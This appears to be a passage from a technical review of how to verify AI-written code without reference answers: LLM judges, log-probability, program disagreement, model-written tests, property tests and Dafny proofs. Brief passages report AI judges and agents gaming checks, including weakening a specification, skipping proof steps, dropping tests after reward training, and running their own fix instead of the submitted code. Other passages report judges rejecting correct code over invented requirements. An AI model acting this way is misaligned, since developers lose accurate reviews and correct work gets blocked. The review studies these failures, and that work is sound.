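All the members of this panel were the same model, GPT-4o mini, so they may share blind spots. Buvanesh and colleagues show why averaging doesn't remove these. Let p be the chance that a judge scores a particular faulty program at least as high as a particular correct one. Then

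p = p² + p(1 − p).

The first term is the squared bias, or systematic error, and the second is the variance, or random error. If the judge's choice is a coin flip, p is 0.5 and each term is 0.25. If the judge prefers the faulty program every time, the variance is zero and all the error is bias. Averaging scores from repeated judgments makes the judge more consistent, but on some pairs it becomes consistently wrong.

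In experiments, models repeatedly scored their own solutions to mathematics, programming and puzzle problems. Variance generally kept falling with more repetitions, while bias fell at first and then levelled off. Bias would eventually make up an estimated 91% to 99% of the remaining error. The same pattern appeared when Gemini 3.1 Pro chose among eight of its own attempts at command-line tasks. However many times it repeated the scoring, its choices stayed about nine percentage points below those of a perfect chooser. In a preliminary experiment, having other models judge a small model's work, instead of the small model itself, reduced the bias.

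Combining kinds of evidence may also help. *Benchmarking Code Verification Strategies with LLMs-as-a-judge* found that predicting correctness and generating tests both work poorly on harder problems, and that a method combining generated tests with implicit verification did better than either.

### Scoring code by its probability

Log-probability scoring doesn't ask the model for an opinion. It measures how likely the model would have been to write this exact program, given the task. A language model writes text in small pieces called tokens and assigns a probability to each possible next token. The score adds up the logarithms of these probabilities:

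log P(code | task) = Σ log P(token i | task, all earlier tokens).

The two versions of `anti_shuffle` are identical up to the opening bracket of the list, after which the correct one continues with `''` and the faulty one with `sorted`. If the model gives these probabilities of 0.5 and 0.1, the faulty version's total log-probability is lower by ln(0.5/0.1), or about 1.6, at that point. Every further token lowers the total, which favors shorter programs, so one can divide the total by the number of tokens.

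Scoring a program by the probabilities a model assigns to its text takes little compute, since the model reads the program once and writes nothing. The score also doesn't depend on random sampling. But the method requires probabilities for text that the model did not write, which many commercial services do not provide. It is best suited to catching small slips that make a line unusual compared with the code the model was trained on.

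*Semantic vs. Structural Signals* (Fedrushkov, He and colleagues, 2026) used HumanEval-X to compare log-probability with explicit judges, which give a score when asked. The explicit judges, especially the larger models, did well on model-generated code. But they failed to tell correct solutions from copies with one minimal change. Log-probability was weaker on generated code, but it consistently ranked the original solution above its altered copy.

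The first half of this result probably arises because an explicit judge checks whether the approach fits the task, and a program with one wrong symbol still has the right approach. Log-probability reflects the wrong symbol directly. It works less well on generated code, perhaps because models tend to assign high probability to model-written programs, correct or not. The original HumanEval solutions have also been public since 2021, so some models may assign them high probability because the solutions were in their training data.

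The altered copies were an unusually easy test for log-probability because each could be compared with a correct version that differed in only one place. Without a reference solution, there is only one program and its score, and a low score may mean either that the program contains a mistake or that it solves the problem in an unusual way.

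## What running or proving code can show without an answer key

The faulty `anti_shuffle` crashes on every sentence it is given, so running it once would reveal the error. Most faulty programs instead return something plausible, and without an answer key there is nothing to compare that output with. One remedy is to have the model write the program again and compare the two versions.

### Disagreement between programs

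Valentin and colleagues sample several programs from one model for the same task, run them on the same inputs and look for differences. Let X be an input drawn at random from expected use, p a program that the model writes for the task, and f the correct function. The pointwise error is the chance that the program gives a wrong output:

error = P(p(X) ≠ f(X)).

Incoherence is the chance that two programs sampled from the model give different outputs on the same input:

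incoherence = P(p₁(X) ≠ p₂(X)).

Anyone who can run the programs can estimate incoherence, even without knowing f. It also sets a limit on the error, because f has only one output for each input. If p₁ and p₂ give different outputs, they can't both match f, so at least one of them is wrong. The chance that they differ is therefore no greater than the chance that p₁ is wrong plus the chance that p₂ is wrong. Both programs come from the same model and the same task, so each of these chances equals the error, and

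incoherence ≤ 2 × error.

The error is at least half the incoherence, which is the probability that two programs disagree. Suppose that on some input 70% of a model's programs are right and the other 30% share one wrong output. Two programs chosen at random disagree with probability 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42. Someone who knew only this probability could conclude that the error is at least 0.21, although it is actually 0.30.

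| Outputs on one input | Error | Incoherence | Error must be at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% right, 30% share one wrong output | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.21 |
| 70% right, 30% wrong in ways that all differ | 0.30 | 0.51 | 0.255 |
| 30% right, 70% share one wrong output | 0.70 | 0.42 | 0.21 |
| All share one wrong output | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Swapping the shares of right and wrong programs leaves the incoherence at 0.42, so disagreement is evidence of a mistake but doesn't show which programs are wrong. If every program makes the same mistake, there is no disagreement.

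Valentin and colleagues tested 16 models on MBPP and HumanEval to find out how often disagreement between programs reveals errors. Each model wrote ten programs per task. The researchers ran them on 1,000 inputs made by altering the benchmarks' own test inputs, and used the reference solutions to find the tasks on which a model had made any error. For the average model, the programs disagreed on 69% of those tasks in MBPP and 66% in HumanEval.

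The average error was lower on tasks where all the programs agreed, though programs that agreed could still be wrong. It was 19% on MBPP, compared with 30% over all tasks, and 5% on HumanEval, compared with 11%.

The researchers also ranked the models by the share of tasks on which each model's programs did not disagree. The order was very close to the one from the reference solutions, with rank correlations of 0.92 and 0.94, where 1 means an identical order. This helps compare models without writing reference solutions, but a model's good rank does not show whether a particular program it wrote is correct.

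Sampling more programs per task reveals more errors. With GPT-4o on MBPP, two programs flagged 40% of the tasks with errors, ten flagged 72%, and fifty flagged 81%. Going from ten programs to fifty raised the cost from about $9 to $44.

These averages combine very different results for different models. Disagreement flagged 94% of the MBPP tasks on which the small model Llama 3 8B made errors, but only 48% for Claude 4 Opus and 40% for Claude 4 Sonnet. On HumanEval, the figures for the two Claude models were 30% and 28%. The Claude models made far fewer errors than Llama, but when they got a task wrong, they tended to get it wrong the same way every time. If that pattern holds for newer models, the method will be least effective for the models people prefer to use.

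### When several outputs are right

Valentin and colleagues write that their method never produces false positives, meaning that it never flags a task on which the model makes no errors. This follows from the bound, because the incoherence must be zero when the error is zero. But the bound assumes that only one function is correct. If a task is to remove duplicates from a list of numbers and return the rest in any order, half the programs might keep the original order and half might sort the numbers. The incoherence could then be 0.5 on some inputs, even though every program is correct.

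*Djinnlang* (2026), a proposal for a programming language with a language model in its compiler, counts a function as unambiguously specified only if any two functions that satisfy the specification must return the same outputs for the same inputs. If two functions written to such a specification return different outputs for the same input, at least one of them is wrong. Few requests in ordinary language meet that standard.

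When programs written for the same request disagree, the request may be unclear. *Clarity Is Not Assumed* (2026) compared programs that models wrote for clear and ambiguous requirements. With GPT-4, the rate of conflict between programs rose from 14% to 28% when the requirements were ambiguous. A disagreement therefore gives a judge reason to ask which output the user wanted for the input where the programs differ, but by itself is not enough reason to reject the code.

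### Agreement on a wrong answer

One MBPP task asks for the maximum value in a list that mixes numbers and text. Every program Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote for it returns the largest number of any kind, but the task's tests require the largest whole number. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (Richter and Papadakis, 2026) uses this case to introduce "detrimental semantic collapse", in which all the sampled programs behave alike and all are wrong.

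With ten programs per task and three models, they found such collapse on about 3% of HumanEval tasks, 10% to 16% of MBPP tasks and 18% to 32% of tasks in LiveCodeBench, a set of competition problems. The MBPP share rose to between 23% and 55% when they used versions of the tasks whose descriptions other researchers had deliberately made ambiguous, incomplete or contradictory.

Some of these failures occur because the description omits a requirement, so the models lack the information to meet it. Asking the user would help most in these cases, but a system that asks only when programs disagree would not ask.

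Larger samples can still miss rare programs that behave differently from the rest. If 1% of a model's programs did so, the chance that 300 samples contained none of them would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. Richter and Papadakis estimate that sampling 300 programs for each of the 378 MBPP tasks with Claude Sonnet 4.5 would cost over $391. Agreement among those samples would show only that the model was consistent.

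Sampling programs from two models helps more than sampling from one. Wei, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Ensemble-Based Uncertainty Estimation for Code Correctness Estimation*, sampled six programs per problem from each of two small models, GLM4-9B and Qwen3-8B. On easy LiveCodeBench problems where at least three of the six programs were wrong, five or more of the six shared the same wrong behaviour 31% of the time for one model and 49% for the other. When the researchers took three programs from each model instead, the figure dropped to 6%. They limit their method to tasks with only one correct behaviour.

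### Tests that a model writes

A model can also write tests, each with an input and the output it expects. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *CodeT*, an influential early method, used such tests to choose among programs even though nobody had checked whether the tests were right. For each HumanEval problem, the same model wrote 100 programs and up to 500 tests. CodeT ran every program on every test, put programs that passed exactly the same tests into a group, and gave each group a score:

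score = number of programs in the group × number of tests they pass.

CodeT then picked a program from the group with the highest score, which is the number of programs in the group multiplied by the number of tests they passed. On one problem, 61 programs passed 218 tests and scored 13,298, while 30 others passed 226 tests and scored 6,780. CodeT therefore chose from the larger group, whose programs were correct. The smaller group got a boundary case wrong, so counting tests alone would have picked the wrong program.

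This raised the share of HumanEval problems that OpenAI's code-davinci-002 solved with a single chosen program from 47.0% to 65.8%. *Consistency Meets Verification* (2026) uses the same kind of agreement to discard faulty tests.

CodeT relies on wrong programs being wrong in different ways, but sometimes several share the same mistake. One problem asked for a list sorted in ascending or descending order, depending on whether the sum of its first and last values was odd or even. The description worded this clumsily, as "sum( first index value, last index value)". Four programs wrongly added up every value in the list and passed 138 tests. Three programs added only the first and last values, as intended, and passed 158. CodeT scores each group by multiplying the number of programs by the number of tests they pass, so the wrong group won by 552 to 474.

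Tests are even weaker evidence when the agent that wrote the code also writes the tests. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) points out that if an agent has misunderstood the specification, its code and tests can agree while both are wrong. For example, if a discount should apply to orders of $100 or more, an agent that misreads this as "over $100" may well write a test that expects no discount at exactly $100, and its incorrect code will pass.

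In *On the risk of coding before testing*, Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) measured this effect with five models. They collected faulty programs that models had written, then asked for tests both in a fresh session with only the task description and in a session that already contained the faulty program as the model's own earlier answer. They counted a fault as detected if some test failed on the faulty program and passed on the reference solution.

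Tests written from the description alone detected about 25% of the faults, while tests written after the code detected about 14%. Both figures are low partly because the researchers chose faults that were hard to expose. Neither instructions to reason step by step nor longer sets of tests closed the gap.

In another comparison, models that could see the code detected only 1.9 percentage points more faults when they also had the task description. They seem to have based their expected outputs mainly on the code, including its faults. *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (2026) found the same tendency. When models saw buggy code, 3.8% of their tests treated the buggy behavior as correct and only 3.0% exposed the bug.

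A reviewer can avoid some of this by writing its tests from the specification before it reads the code. If the code is a bug fix, the reviewer can also discard any test of the fix that already passes on the old version. But a reviewer built on the same model as the agent may still misread the specification in the same way. *Who Verifies the Builder?* treats whether a separate session is enough as an open question.

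A test needs the right expected output as well as an input that reveals the fault. *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) examined tests for which models had fault-triggering inputs and a written description of the intended behaviour. Even after correction, those tests detected at most about 30% of the faults.

### Properties that every right answer has

A property test avoids the need to know the exact output. It checks a rule that should hold for every input, and a program generates many random inputs in search of one that breaks the rule. Jing, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PBT-Bench*, illustrate this with a faulty sorting function:

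```
def qsort(xs):
    if not xs: return []
    p = xs[0]
    return (qsort([x for x in xs[1:] if x < p]) + [p]
            + qsort([x for x in xs[1:] if x > p]))
```

The function takes the first number, p, sorts the smaller and larger numbers separately, and puts the smaller ones before p and the larger ones after it. It drops any other copies of p, so [3, 1, 3, 2] becomes [1, 2, 3].

Sorting a list twice should give the same result as sorting it once, or f(f(x)) = f(x). The faulty function satisfies this rule, because sorting [1, 2, 3] again gives [1, 2, 3]. A function that returned its input unchanged would satisfy it too. The faulty function also passes a check that the output is in ascending order. It fails only the check that the output contains the same numbers as the input, each the same number of times.

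If a program sorts a list of whole numbers, only one output can be in order and contain the same numbers as the input, so checking for both is as good as having an answer key. Most property checks don't rule out every wrong output, so a program that passes them may still be wrong.

A property can also accept more than one correct output. If the task is to remove duplicates from a list, a test can check that the output contains each number from the input exactly once and nothing else. For the input [3, 1, 3, 2], both [3, 1, 2] and [1, 2, 3] pass, while the unchanged list fails.

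Someone still has to think of the right property and generate inputs that could violate it. To test how well models do this, Jing and colleagues planted 365 bugs in 40 Python libraries, choosing bugs that ordinary random inputs would rarely trigger. The models had to work out the rules from each library's documentation. When told to write property tests, they found 42% to 83% of the bugs, depending on the model. Claude Opus 4.8 found 81%, but with more open-ended instructions it tended to stop after exposing a single bug.

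Property tests also find bugs that nobody planted. In *Agentic Property-Based Testing*, Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues (2025) ran an agent on 100 Python packages and got 984 bug reports, at about $5.56 each. One confirmed bug was in NumPy, a widely used numerical library, where a function that draws random numbers from a distribution with no negative values sometimes returned negative ones.

The researchers checked a sample of 50 reports by hand and found that 56% described real bugs. The agent could not reliably tell a bug from a deliberate design choice. For example, it reported that a function for the date of Easter sometimes returned a day other than Sunday. The package's maintainers replied that this was intended, because the function can use the older Julian calendar, though they agreed that it was confusing. A rule that seems obvious to a judge, such as Easter falling on a Sunday, may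 not be part of the specification.

The approach also works beyond Python libraries. In *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests*, Naziri, Qin and colleagues (2026) applied it to ten large programs, including databases and compilers, and filed 180 bug reports. Forty-four duplicated other people's reports. Maintainers have confirmed 65 of the remaining 136 and fixed 23.

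### Proof and the specification gap

Random inputs can miss a rare fault, but a proof covers every input. In Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker, the programmer writes conditions next to the code. *From Natural Language to Verified Code* (2026) describes the main two. A precondition, marked `requires`, limits the inputs that the program has to handle. A postcondition, marked `ensures`, describes what must be true of the output. Dafny then tries to prove that

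for every input x, if pre(x) holds, then post(x, p(x)) holds.

If a checker proves that a program meets its formal specification, the program needs no further testing against that specification. If the proof fails, the program may be wrong, or it may be correct but too hard for the checker to verify without help.

Everything then depends on whether the conditions describe what the user wanted. Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, use the task of finding the largest number in a list. Here is their point in a shortened form:

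```
method Max(nums: seq<int>) returns (result: int)
  ensures result >= 0
{
  result := 0;
}
```

This program should return the largest number in a list, but it always returns 0, which is wrong for [5, 3, 7]. The proof still succeeds because the only postcondition is that the result must not be negative. A proper specification would require that the result is in the list and that no number in the list is larger. Without the first requirement, a program that returns the largest number plus one would also satisfy the specification.

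AI-written specifications often have such gaps, or leave out the postcondition altogether. Vempaty and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.7 to reproduce an earlier method that writes programs in Dafny and translates them into Python. Dafny accepted 99.1% of the programs for HumanEval, but 94.7% of those had no postcondition, so Dafny had checked things like whether the program eventually stops, but not whether its output was right. The evidence that most of the programs were good came instead from HumanEval's basic tests, which 92.6% of all attempts passed.

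The researchers also built their own system, which requires every part of a program to have a postcondition that refers to a separate specification. On one set of Rust tasks, 1,080 of 2,080 attempts produced fully verified programs, and on another, 1,545 of 6,870 did. Of these verified programs, 11.5% in the first set and 14.8% in the second still failed hidden tests. A weak specification is one likely cause, but the researchers did not rule out others, such as faulty tests or errors in translating the code from Dafny to Rust.

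An agent could also get a program accepted by weakening its specification or by telling the checker to skip part of the proof. *AxDafny* (2026) therefore starts from a specification that its evaluation treats as trusted, and checks that the agent has not changed it or skipped any of the proof. The method still needs a good specification to start from.

One way to check a specification is to turn its postcondition into a small program and run it on outputs already known to be right or wrong. The condition `result >= 0` would fail this check because it accepts 0 as the largest number in [5, 3, 7]. Vempaty and colleagues applied this check and others to 1,316 programs from the larger Rust set, all of which were verified and had passed the hidden tests. Only 535 (41%) passed every check, so even working code often has an inadequate formal specification.

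Testing whether formal conditions match the original request requires examples of right and wrong outputs. Without an answer key, those examples are missing, so a person or a model has to read the conditions and decide whether they match. *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code* (2026) concludes that writing a correct specification still needs a human.

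## Agreement with test results on short programs

Judges with similar accuracy can make very different mistakes, which are hidden when studies report agreement with hidden tests as a single accuracy figure, as many do. *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) tested twelve models on equal numbers of correct and faulty programs. GPT-4.1 was right 70% of the time and Llama 3.3 70B 66% of the time. GPT-4.1 accepted only 2% of the faulty programs, while Llama accepted 26%. Their accuracy was close because GPT-4.1 also rejected 59% of the correct programs, compared with 41% for Llama.

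Accuracy also depends on the mix of correct and incorrect programs. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Verdict*, collected programs written for programming contests. Two thirds of them were wrong, so a judge that rejected everything would be 67% accurate. Without running code, the small model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B scored 66% on the easier problems and 65% on the harder ones. We can't tell from those scores alone whether it could distinguish correct programs from incorrect ones.

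The same problem appeared when Deng and colleagues trained a judge. In a trial run, they rewarded it only for correct verdicts, on a training set where 85% of the programs were wrong. The judge largely stopped testing the programs, dropping from 4.9 tool calls per program to less than one. Its accuracy on separate validation programs stayed between 56% and 58%.

### The first tests, in 2025

Crupi, Tufano and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization*, asked eight models to judge 1,405 Java and 1,281 Python functions. These models had written most of the functions, and people had written the rest. The judges saw the task description, the function's signature (its name and inputs) and the code, but no reference solution.

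The tasks came from CoderEval, a benchmark of 460 problems. Crupi and colleagues first dropped 86 of them because either the reference solution failed the tests or a function with no useful content passed them.

GPT-4-turbo was the best judge. It accepted 50% of the wrong Java functions and rejected 28% of the correct ones. For Python, it accepted 35% of the wrong functions and rejected 54% of the correct ones. If a judge ignored the code and accepted a fixed share of programs at random, these two error rates would add up to 100%. GPT-4-turbo's added up to 78% for Java and 89% for Python. The smallest model, DeepSeek Coder 1.3B, accepted about four in five Java functions whether or not they worked, so its error rates for Java added up to 97%.

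The researchers also manually examined a sample of errors from all eight models. In 37% of the false acceptances, the judge overlooked faulty behaviour. In 32% it lacked information about other code that the function needed, and in 27% the task description was ambiguous. Hallucination was the most common cause of false rejections, at 33%. In these cases, the judge objected to statements that were not in the code or reported features as missing when they were present.

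Planted bugs were much easier to find. Crupi and colleagues took 332 functions that both GPT-4-turbo and GPT-3.5-turbo had correctly accepted, and used a program to introduce a small bug into each. Both models rejected at least 88% of the altered functions. However, GPT-4-turbo also rejected 21% of the Java functions and 36% of the Python ones after a rewrite that left their behaviour unchanged, so many of its original acceptances depended on how the code was written.

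*CodeJudgeBench* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which appeared in the same month, tested 26 judges on 5,352 pairs of answers to contest problems. Each problem called for writing code, repairing it, or predicting the expected output for a test. One answer in each pair was correct and the other was wrong, and the judge had to pick the correct one. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. Because the judge never evaluates one program alone, the results contain no false acceptance or false rejection rate.

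Reasoning models did better than the others. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 82% and Claude 4 Sonnet 80%, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which did not reason at length before answering, scored 59%. The small reasoning model Qwen3-8B scored 66%, ahead of a 70-billion-parameter model that Meta had trained specifically as a judge (56%).

Swapping the order of the two answers changed some judges' accuracy by up to 14 percentage points, though Gemini 2.5 Pro's stayed fairly steady. When the judges instead scored each answer separately from 1 to 5, about half of the pairs tied.

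Choosing from a larger set was harder. Jiang and colleagues sampled five programs per problem and counted a success only if the judge preferred a correct program to every wrong one. Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded in 82% of cases when Claude 3.7 Sonnet had written the programs, but in only 42% when it had written them itself. All the other judges also did worse on Gemini's programs, perhaps because the errors in them were subtler. The drop is therefore not clear evidence that Gemini is especially bad at spotting its own mistakes.

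### Judges that reject correct code

*Uncovering Systematic Failures of LLMs in Verifying Code Against Natural Language Specifications* (Jin and Chen, August 2025) tested three models only on correct programs, drawn from HumanEval, MBPP and QuixBugs, a small set of classic algorithms. When asked for a plain yes or no on the HumanEval programs, GPT-4o accepted 52%, Gemini 2.0 Flash 59% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 78%. These figures measure only false rejection, not overall accuracy, so a judge that accepted every program would have scored 100%.

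The models were stricter when the prompt also asked for an explanation and a corrected version of any program they rejected. With this prompt, GPT-4o accepted only 11% of the correct HumanEval programs.

A larger study by the same researchers supplied the missing half. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, paired each correct program with a buggy one and tested five models. These are the results for HumanEval:

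| Judge | Verdict only: false acceptance | Verdict only: false rejection | Explain and fix: false acceptance | Explain and fix: false rejection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2% | 26% | 0% | 73% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2% | 26% | 1% | 36% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 9% | 26% | 5% | 34% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 7% | 36% | 5% | 49% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17% | 57% | 6% | 84% |

All five models missed fewer bugs with the longer prompt, but they also rejected more correct programs. With that prompt, GPT-4o stopped accepting buggy programs but rejected nearly three quarters of the correct ones. Its false rejection rate with the short prompt was 26%, well below the 48% from the earlier study, even though both studies used the same benchmark and the same kind of prompt. Differences this large make it risky to compare rates across studies.

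Jin and Chen sorted 4,190 explanations for false rejections by their main complaint. Nearly half (48%) cited a supposed error in the program's logic, often without giving an input on which the program would fail. Another 14% relied on an invented requirement, 13% cited a supposed mistake at a boundary, such as `<` where `<=` belonged, and 12% were based on a misreading of the task. Complaints about style or speed were rare.

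### A replication with newer models

In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, Farrag (2026) repeated this study in November 2026 with six newer models from six companies, including Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Each model judged the original programs with the original prompts, and also judged Java translations of the HumanEval tasks. Farrag first checked whether the labels were right.

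The tests released for MBPP turned out never to run. Each had roughly this form:

```
def check(candidate):
    assert candidate(2, 3) == 5
```

This code defines a check but never calls it, so any program that loads passes. All 533 MBPP programs labelled correct passed, but so did 252 of the buggy ones. Once Farrag called the checks, 26 of those 533 programs failed, and none of the buggy ones passed.

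The 533 pairs also covered only 91 tasks, so one mislabelled program could count against a judge several times. Of the 528 distinct buggy programs, 277 did not compile, mostly because of wrong indentation, which the prompts told the judges to ignore. With the indentation repaired, 28 of these were the same as a correct program. If a judge followed the instructions and accepted those 28, each would have counted as a false acceptance.

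Farrag ran the programs on the strongest public tests available and removed those whose labels the tests contradicted or could not confirm. That left 424 programs labelled correct and 612 labelled buggy. On this audited set, the six models together had a false rejection rate of 10.6% when they gave only a verdict and 16.0% when they also had to explain and fix. Their false acceptance rates were 1.0% and 0.8%.

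Even then, many of the rejections were justified. Farrag ran further inputs and found that 79 of the 424 "correct" programs fail on inputs that their specifications allow. One was supposed to find the smallest natural number whose factorial is divisible by the input. For 7 it returned 6, but 6! is 720, which is not divisible by 7. Many of the faulty programs were Java translations with problems such as integer overflow, where a number grows too large for its type.

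With these programs removed and a few others restored, the false rejection rate fell to 3.7% for verdict-only review and 5.9% for explain-and-fix review. The table shows how the rate changed from the original study to these figures.

| Models and labels | Verdict only | Explain and fix |
|---|---|---|
| Five models in the original study | 41.9% | 60.7% |
| Farrag's six models, same programs and scoring | 14.9% | 20.3% |
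| Farrag's six models, audited labels, Java added | 10.6% | 16.0% |
| Farrag's six models, labels corrected with further inputs | 3.7% | 5.9% |

False rejections fell most with the new models, but Farrag also changed the sampling settings and system prompt, so the models may not account for the whole drop. Many of the remaining "false" rejections were accurate criticisms of faulty programs.

The corrected rates are somewhat uncertain. Of the 79 programs, 29 fail only at a numeric limit, which some users would not count as a defect. If those programs count as correct, the rates are 5.0% and 8.7%. Farrag also searched mainly among programs that at least one model had rejected, so faulty programs that every model accepted may still be counted as correct. That would make the false rejection rate look too low.

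### Explanations, fixes and test runs

Explain-and-fix review caught almost no additional bugs, but it gave developers an explanation and a proposed fix to check. The explanation identified the planted bug in 99.5% of correct rejections, according to a model grader. The proposed fix passed the task's tests in 93.1% of these rejections, and in 85.1% of those on the tasks with the strongest tests.

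Fixes to working code were riskier. Of the 121 fixes to programs that Farrag had not shown to be faulty, 35 (29%) failed the tests or did not run. A developer who applied every suggestion would therefore break some correct programs.

Farrag also tried showing the models the value that the program returned for each example in the task description, along with the value it should have returned. On the audited labels, this lowered false rejection by 1.5 percentage points and false acceptance by 0.5. On the corrected labels, the effect on false rejection was 0.4 points, too small to distinguish from zero. For Claude Opus 5.5, a stronger model that Farrag tested separately, false rejection on the audited labels rose by 2.4 points.

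Printed examples probably help so little because they tend to show ordinary cases, and a program that passes them can still fail on unusual ones. When a fix and a "correct" program gave different outputs, the input was often unusual, such as a very large integer, text with accented letters or an array with repeated values.

Reviewers that could run code did not always run the program they were reviewing. Farrag gave 300 HumanEval programs to OpenAI's Codex agent, which used GPT-6.2 Astra. The agent accepted none of the 157 buggy programs but rejected 26 of the 143 labelled correct (18%). It used commands in 171 reviews. In 168 of these, it first replaced the program with its own fix and ran only the fix. It ran the program as submitted in just one. Running only the fix does not show whether the original program had the alleged fault.

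Jin and Chen proposed a simple filter that runs both the submitted program and the judge's fix on generated inputs and on the tests. It overturns a rejection if the two programs behave identically, or if the fix fails where the original does not. In Farrag's study, the filter overturned 62 of the 195 rejections of Python programs labelled correct, but it also raised false acceptance from 0.8% to 1.2%. It did about as well with only the examples in the task description as with hidden tests, so it can work without an answer key.

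The comparisons also exposed faulty labels. In 64 cases, the fix and the program labeled correct gave different outputs on an input that the task allowed. The task description supported the fix in 57 of those cases and the original program in two.

The tests a model judge writes can reject many more correct solutions than its direct verdicts do. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) compared the two on solutions to short tasks. Models judged correctness reasonably well from the description and the code, with F1 scores of 0.74 to 0.90. The test suites they wrote rejected at least 94% of the wrong solutions but accepted only 19% to 42% of the correct ones. Most of these wrong rejections came from suites that also rejected the reference solution, since suites that accepted it rejected at most 5% of other correct solutions. Without a reference solution, this check can't be used to find the faulty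 suites.

### Circuits written as code

Mahmud's benchmark uses Verilog, a language that engineers use to describe digital circuits. It has 114 designs, each with a correct and a faulty version, and the judge sees the specification and one version at a time. Most of the faulty versions (97) are real mistakes by code-writing models, and engineers planted the rest by hand. The judges could not simulate the circuits. Here are half of the twelve:

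| Judge | False acceptance | False rejection |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.9% | 5.3% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.0% | 13.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.5% | 28.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.8% | 58.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 26.3% | 41.2% |

All the judges except Llama missed at most 3.5% of the faults, so they differed mainly in how often they rejected correct circuits. Together, the twelve models rejected correct versions 325 times and accepted faulty ones 59 times. As in Jin and Chen's study, the judges invented requirements, for example about timing, and misapplied rules of the language.

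Incorrect labels initially distorted these results too. In six further designs, the "faulty" version failed only because of how the simulator handled delays or starting values. Those designs accounted for half of all missed faults before Mahmud removed them.

For 42 designs, Mahmud had both a real mistake and one that a program had planted by changing a single operator or value. Across 504 judgments of each kind, the twelve judges missed the real mistake 28 times and the planted one 9 times. Real mistakes may be harder to spot because the surrounding code was written to fit them, whereas a planted mistake is a single wrong symbol in otherwise sound code.

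The order of the verdict and the reason also mattered. Mahmud's standard prompt asked for the verdict first. In 15 responses, the model gave one verdict and then argued for the opposite. In one, it called a circuit correct but then explained that the circuit computed the reverse of the required function.

Asking for step-by-step reasoning before the verdict raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 70% to 86%, mostly by reducing false rejections. For the three models that benefited most, putting the reason before the verdict raised accuracy by about 8 percentage points even without an instruction to trace the circuit. That instruction didn't help when the verdict still came first. Jin and Chen's prompts asked for the explanation after the verdict, which may partly explain why explanations did not make the judges in their study more accurate.

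Mahmud asked three models each question five times and took the majority answer, but accuracy did not improve for any of them. All five answers agreed in 93% to 94% of cases, so the errors were mostly systematic.

### How many alarms are false

A low false rejection rate can still produce many false alarms if most programs are correct. Suppose that 10 of 100 programs are defective, and apply Farrag's corrected rates for explain-and-fix review, 0.8% false acceptance and 5.9% false rejection:

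- defective programs flagged: 10 × (1 − 0.008) ≈ 9.9
- correct programs flagged: 90 × 0.059 ≈ 5.3

The judge raises about 15.2 alarms, of which 5.3, or about a third, are false. With a verdict alone, it flags 3.3 correct programs and a quarter of its alarms are false. More generally, if d is the share of programs that are defective,

false share of alarms = FRR × (1 − d) / [FRR × (1 − d) + (1 − FAR) × d],

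where FRR and FAR are the false rejection and false acceptance rates. The same judge looks very different as d changes:

| Defective programs per 100 | Defective programs flagged | Correct programs flagged | Share of alarms that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 5.8 | 85% |
| 10 | 9.9 | 5.3 | 35% |
| 30 | 29.8 | 4.1 | 12% |

A better coding agent therefore makes the judge's alarms less trustworthy, even if the judge does not change. When only one program in 100 is defective, a developer would check nearly seven alarms to find it.

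A rate of 5.3 false alarms per 100 programs may be a minor problem if a person checks each one and the explanation points to a specific line and input. But if the pipeline automatically blocks or rewrites every rejected program, false alarms will delay or damage correct programs.

The calculation assumes that 10 of 100 programs are defective. The judge then accepts about 85 programs, and fewer than one in a thousand of those is defective. This result depends on the 0.8% false acceptance rate, which comes from programs whose faults were either planted or caught by ordinary tests.

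### Faults that the tests missed

The 79 faulty programs that Farrag found among the "correct" ones are a harder test of the models, since they had passed the available tests. Under the explain-and-fix prompt, the six models rejected programs labelled correct and gave a usable fix 406 times. Of these rejections, 121 were of programs not shown to be faulty, so the other 285 were of the 79 faulty programs. The models gave about 474 verdicts on those 79 programs, which implies that they accepted them roughly 40% of the time.

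At that rate, a judge given 100 programs, 10 of them defective, would accept four of the defective ones, not 0.1. The true figure for such faults may be higher, because Farrag looked mainly at programs that some model had rejected.

Claude Opus 5.5 appears to have missed most of the faulty programs. On the audited labels, it rejected 3.8% of the "correct" programs under the explain-and-fix prompt, while the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 rejected 18.6%. The lower rate is not evidence of a large improvement, because a perfect judge would have rejected all 79 faulty programs, or 18.6% of the 424. Opus rejected only about 16 programs in total, so it must have accepted at least 63 of the 79. Even if the 29 faults at numeric limits don't matter, it accepted at least 34 of the other 50. It may have detected some of these faults and treated them as unimportant, but a user who saw only the acceptance would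 not know that.

A false acceptance rate near 1% is good evidence that a judge can replace ordinary tests on simple tasks, but weak evidence that it can find errors that those tests miss.

### Short tasks and familiar benchmarks

The programs in these studies are also short. Farrag's are self-contained functions, and Mahmud's circuits run from 6 to 134 lines. HumanEval, MBPP and the source of most of Mahmud's designs are older public benchmarks, so the models may have seen correct solutions in training. Mahmud's judges did better on those designs than on the ones from a newer source, but the newer designs are also longer, so the results don't show whether length or prior exposure explains the difference.

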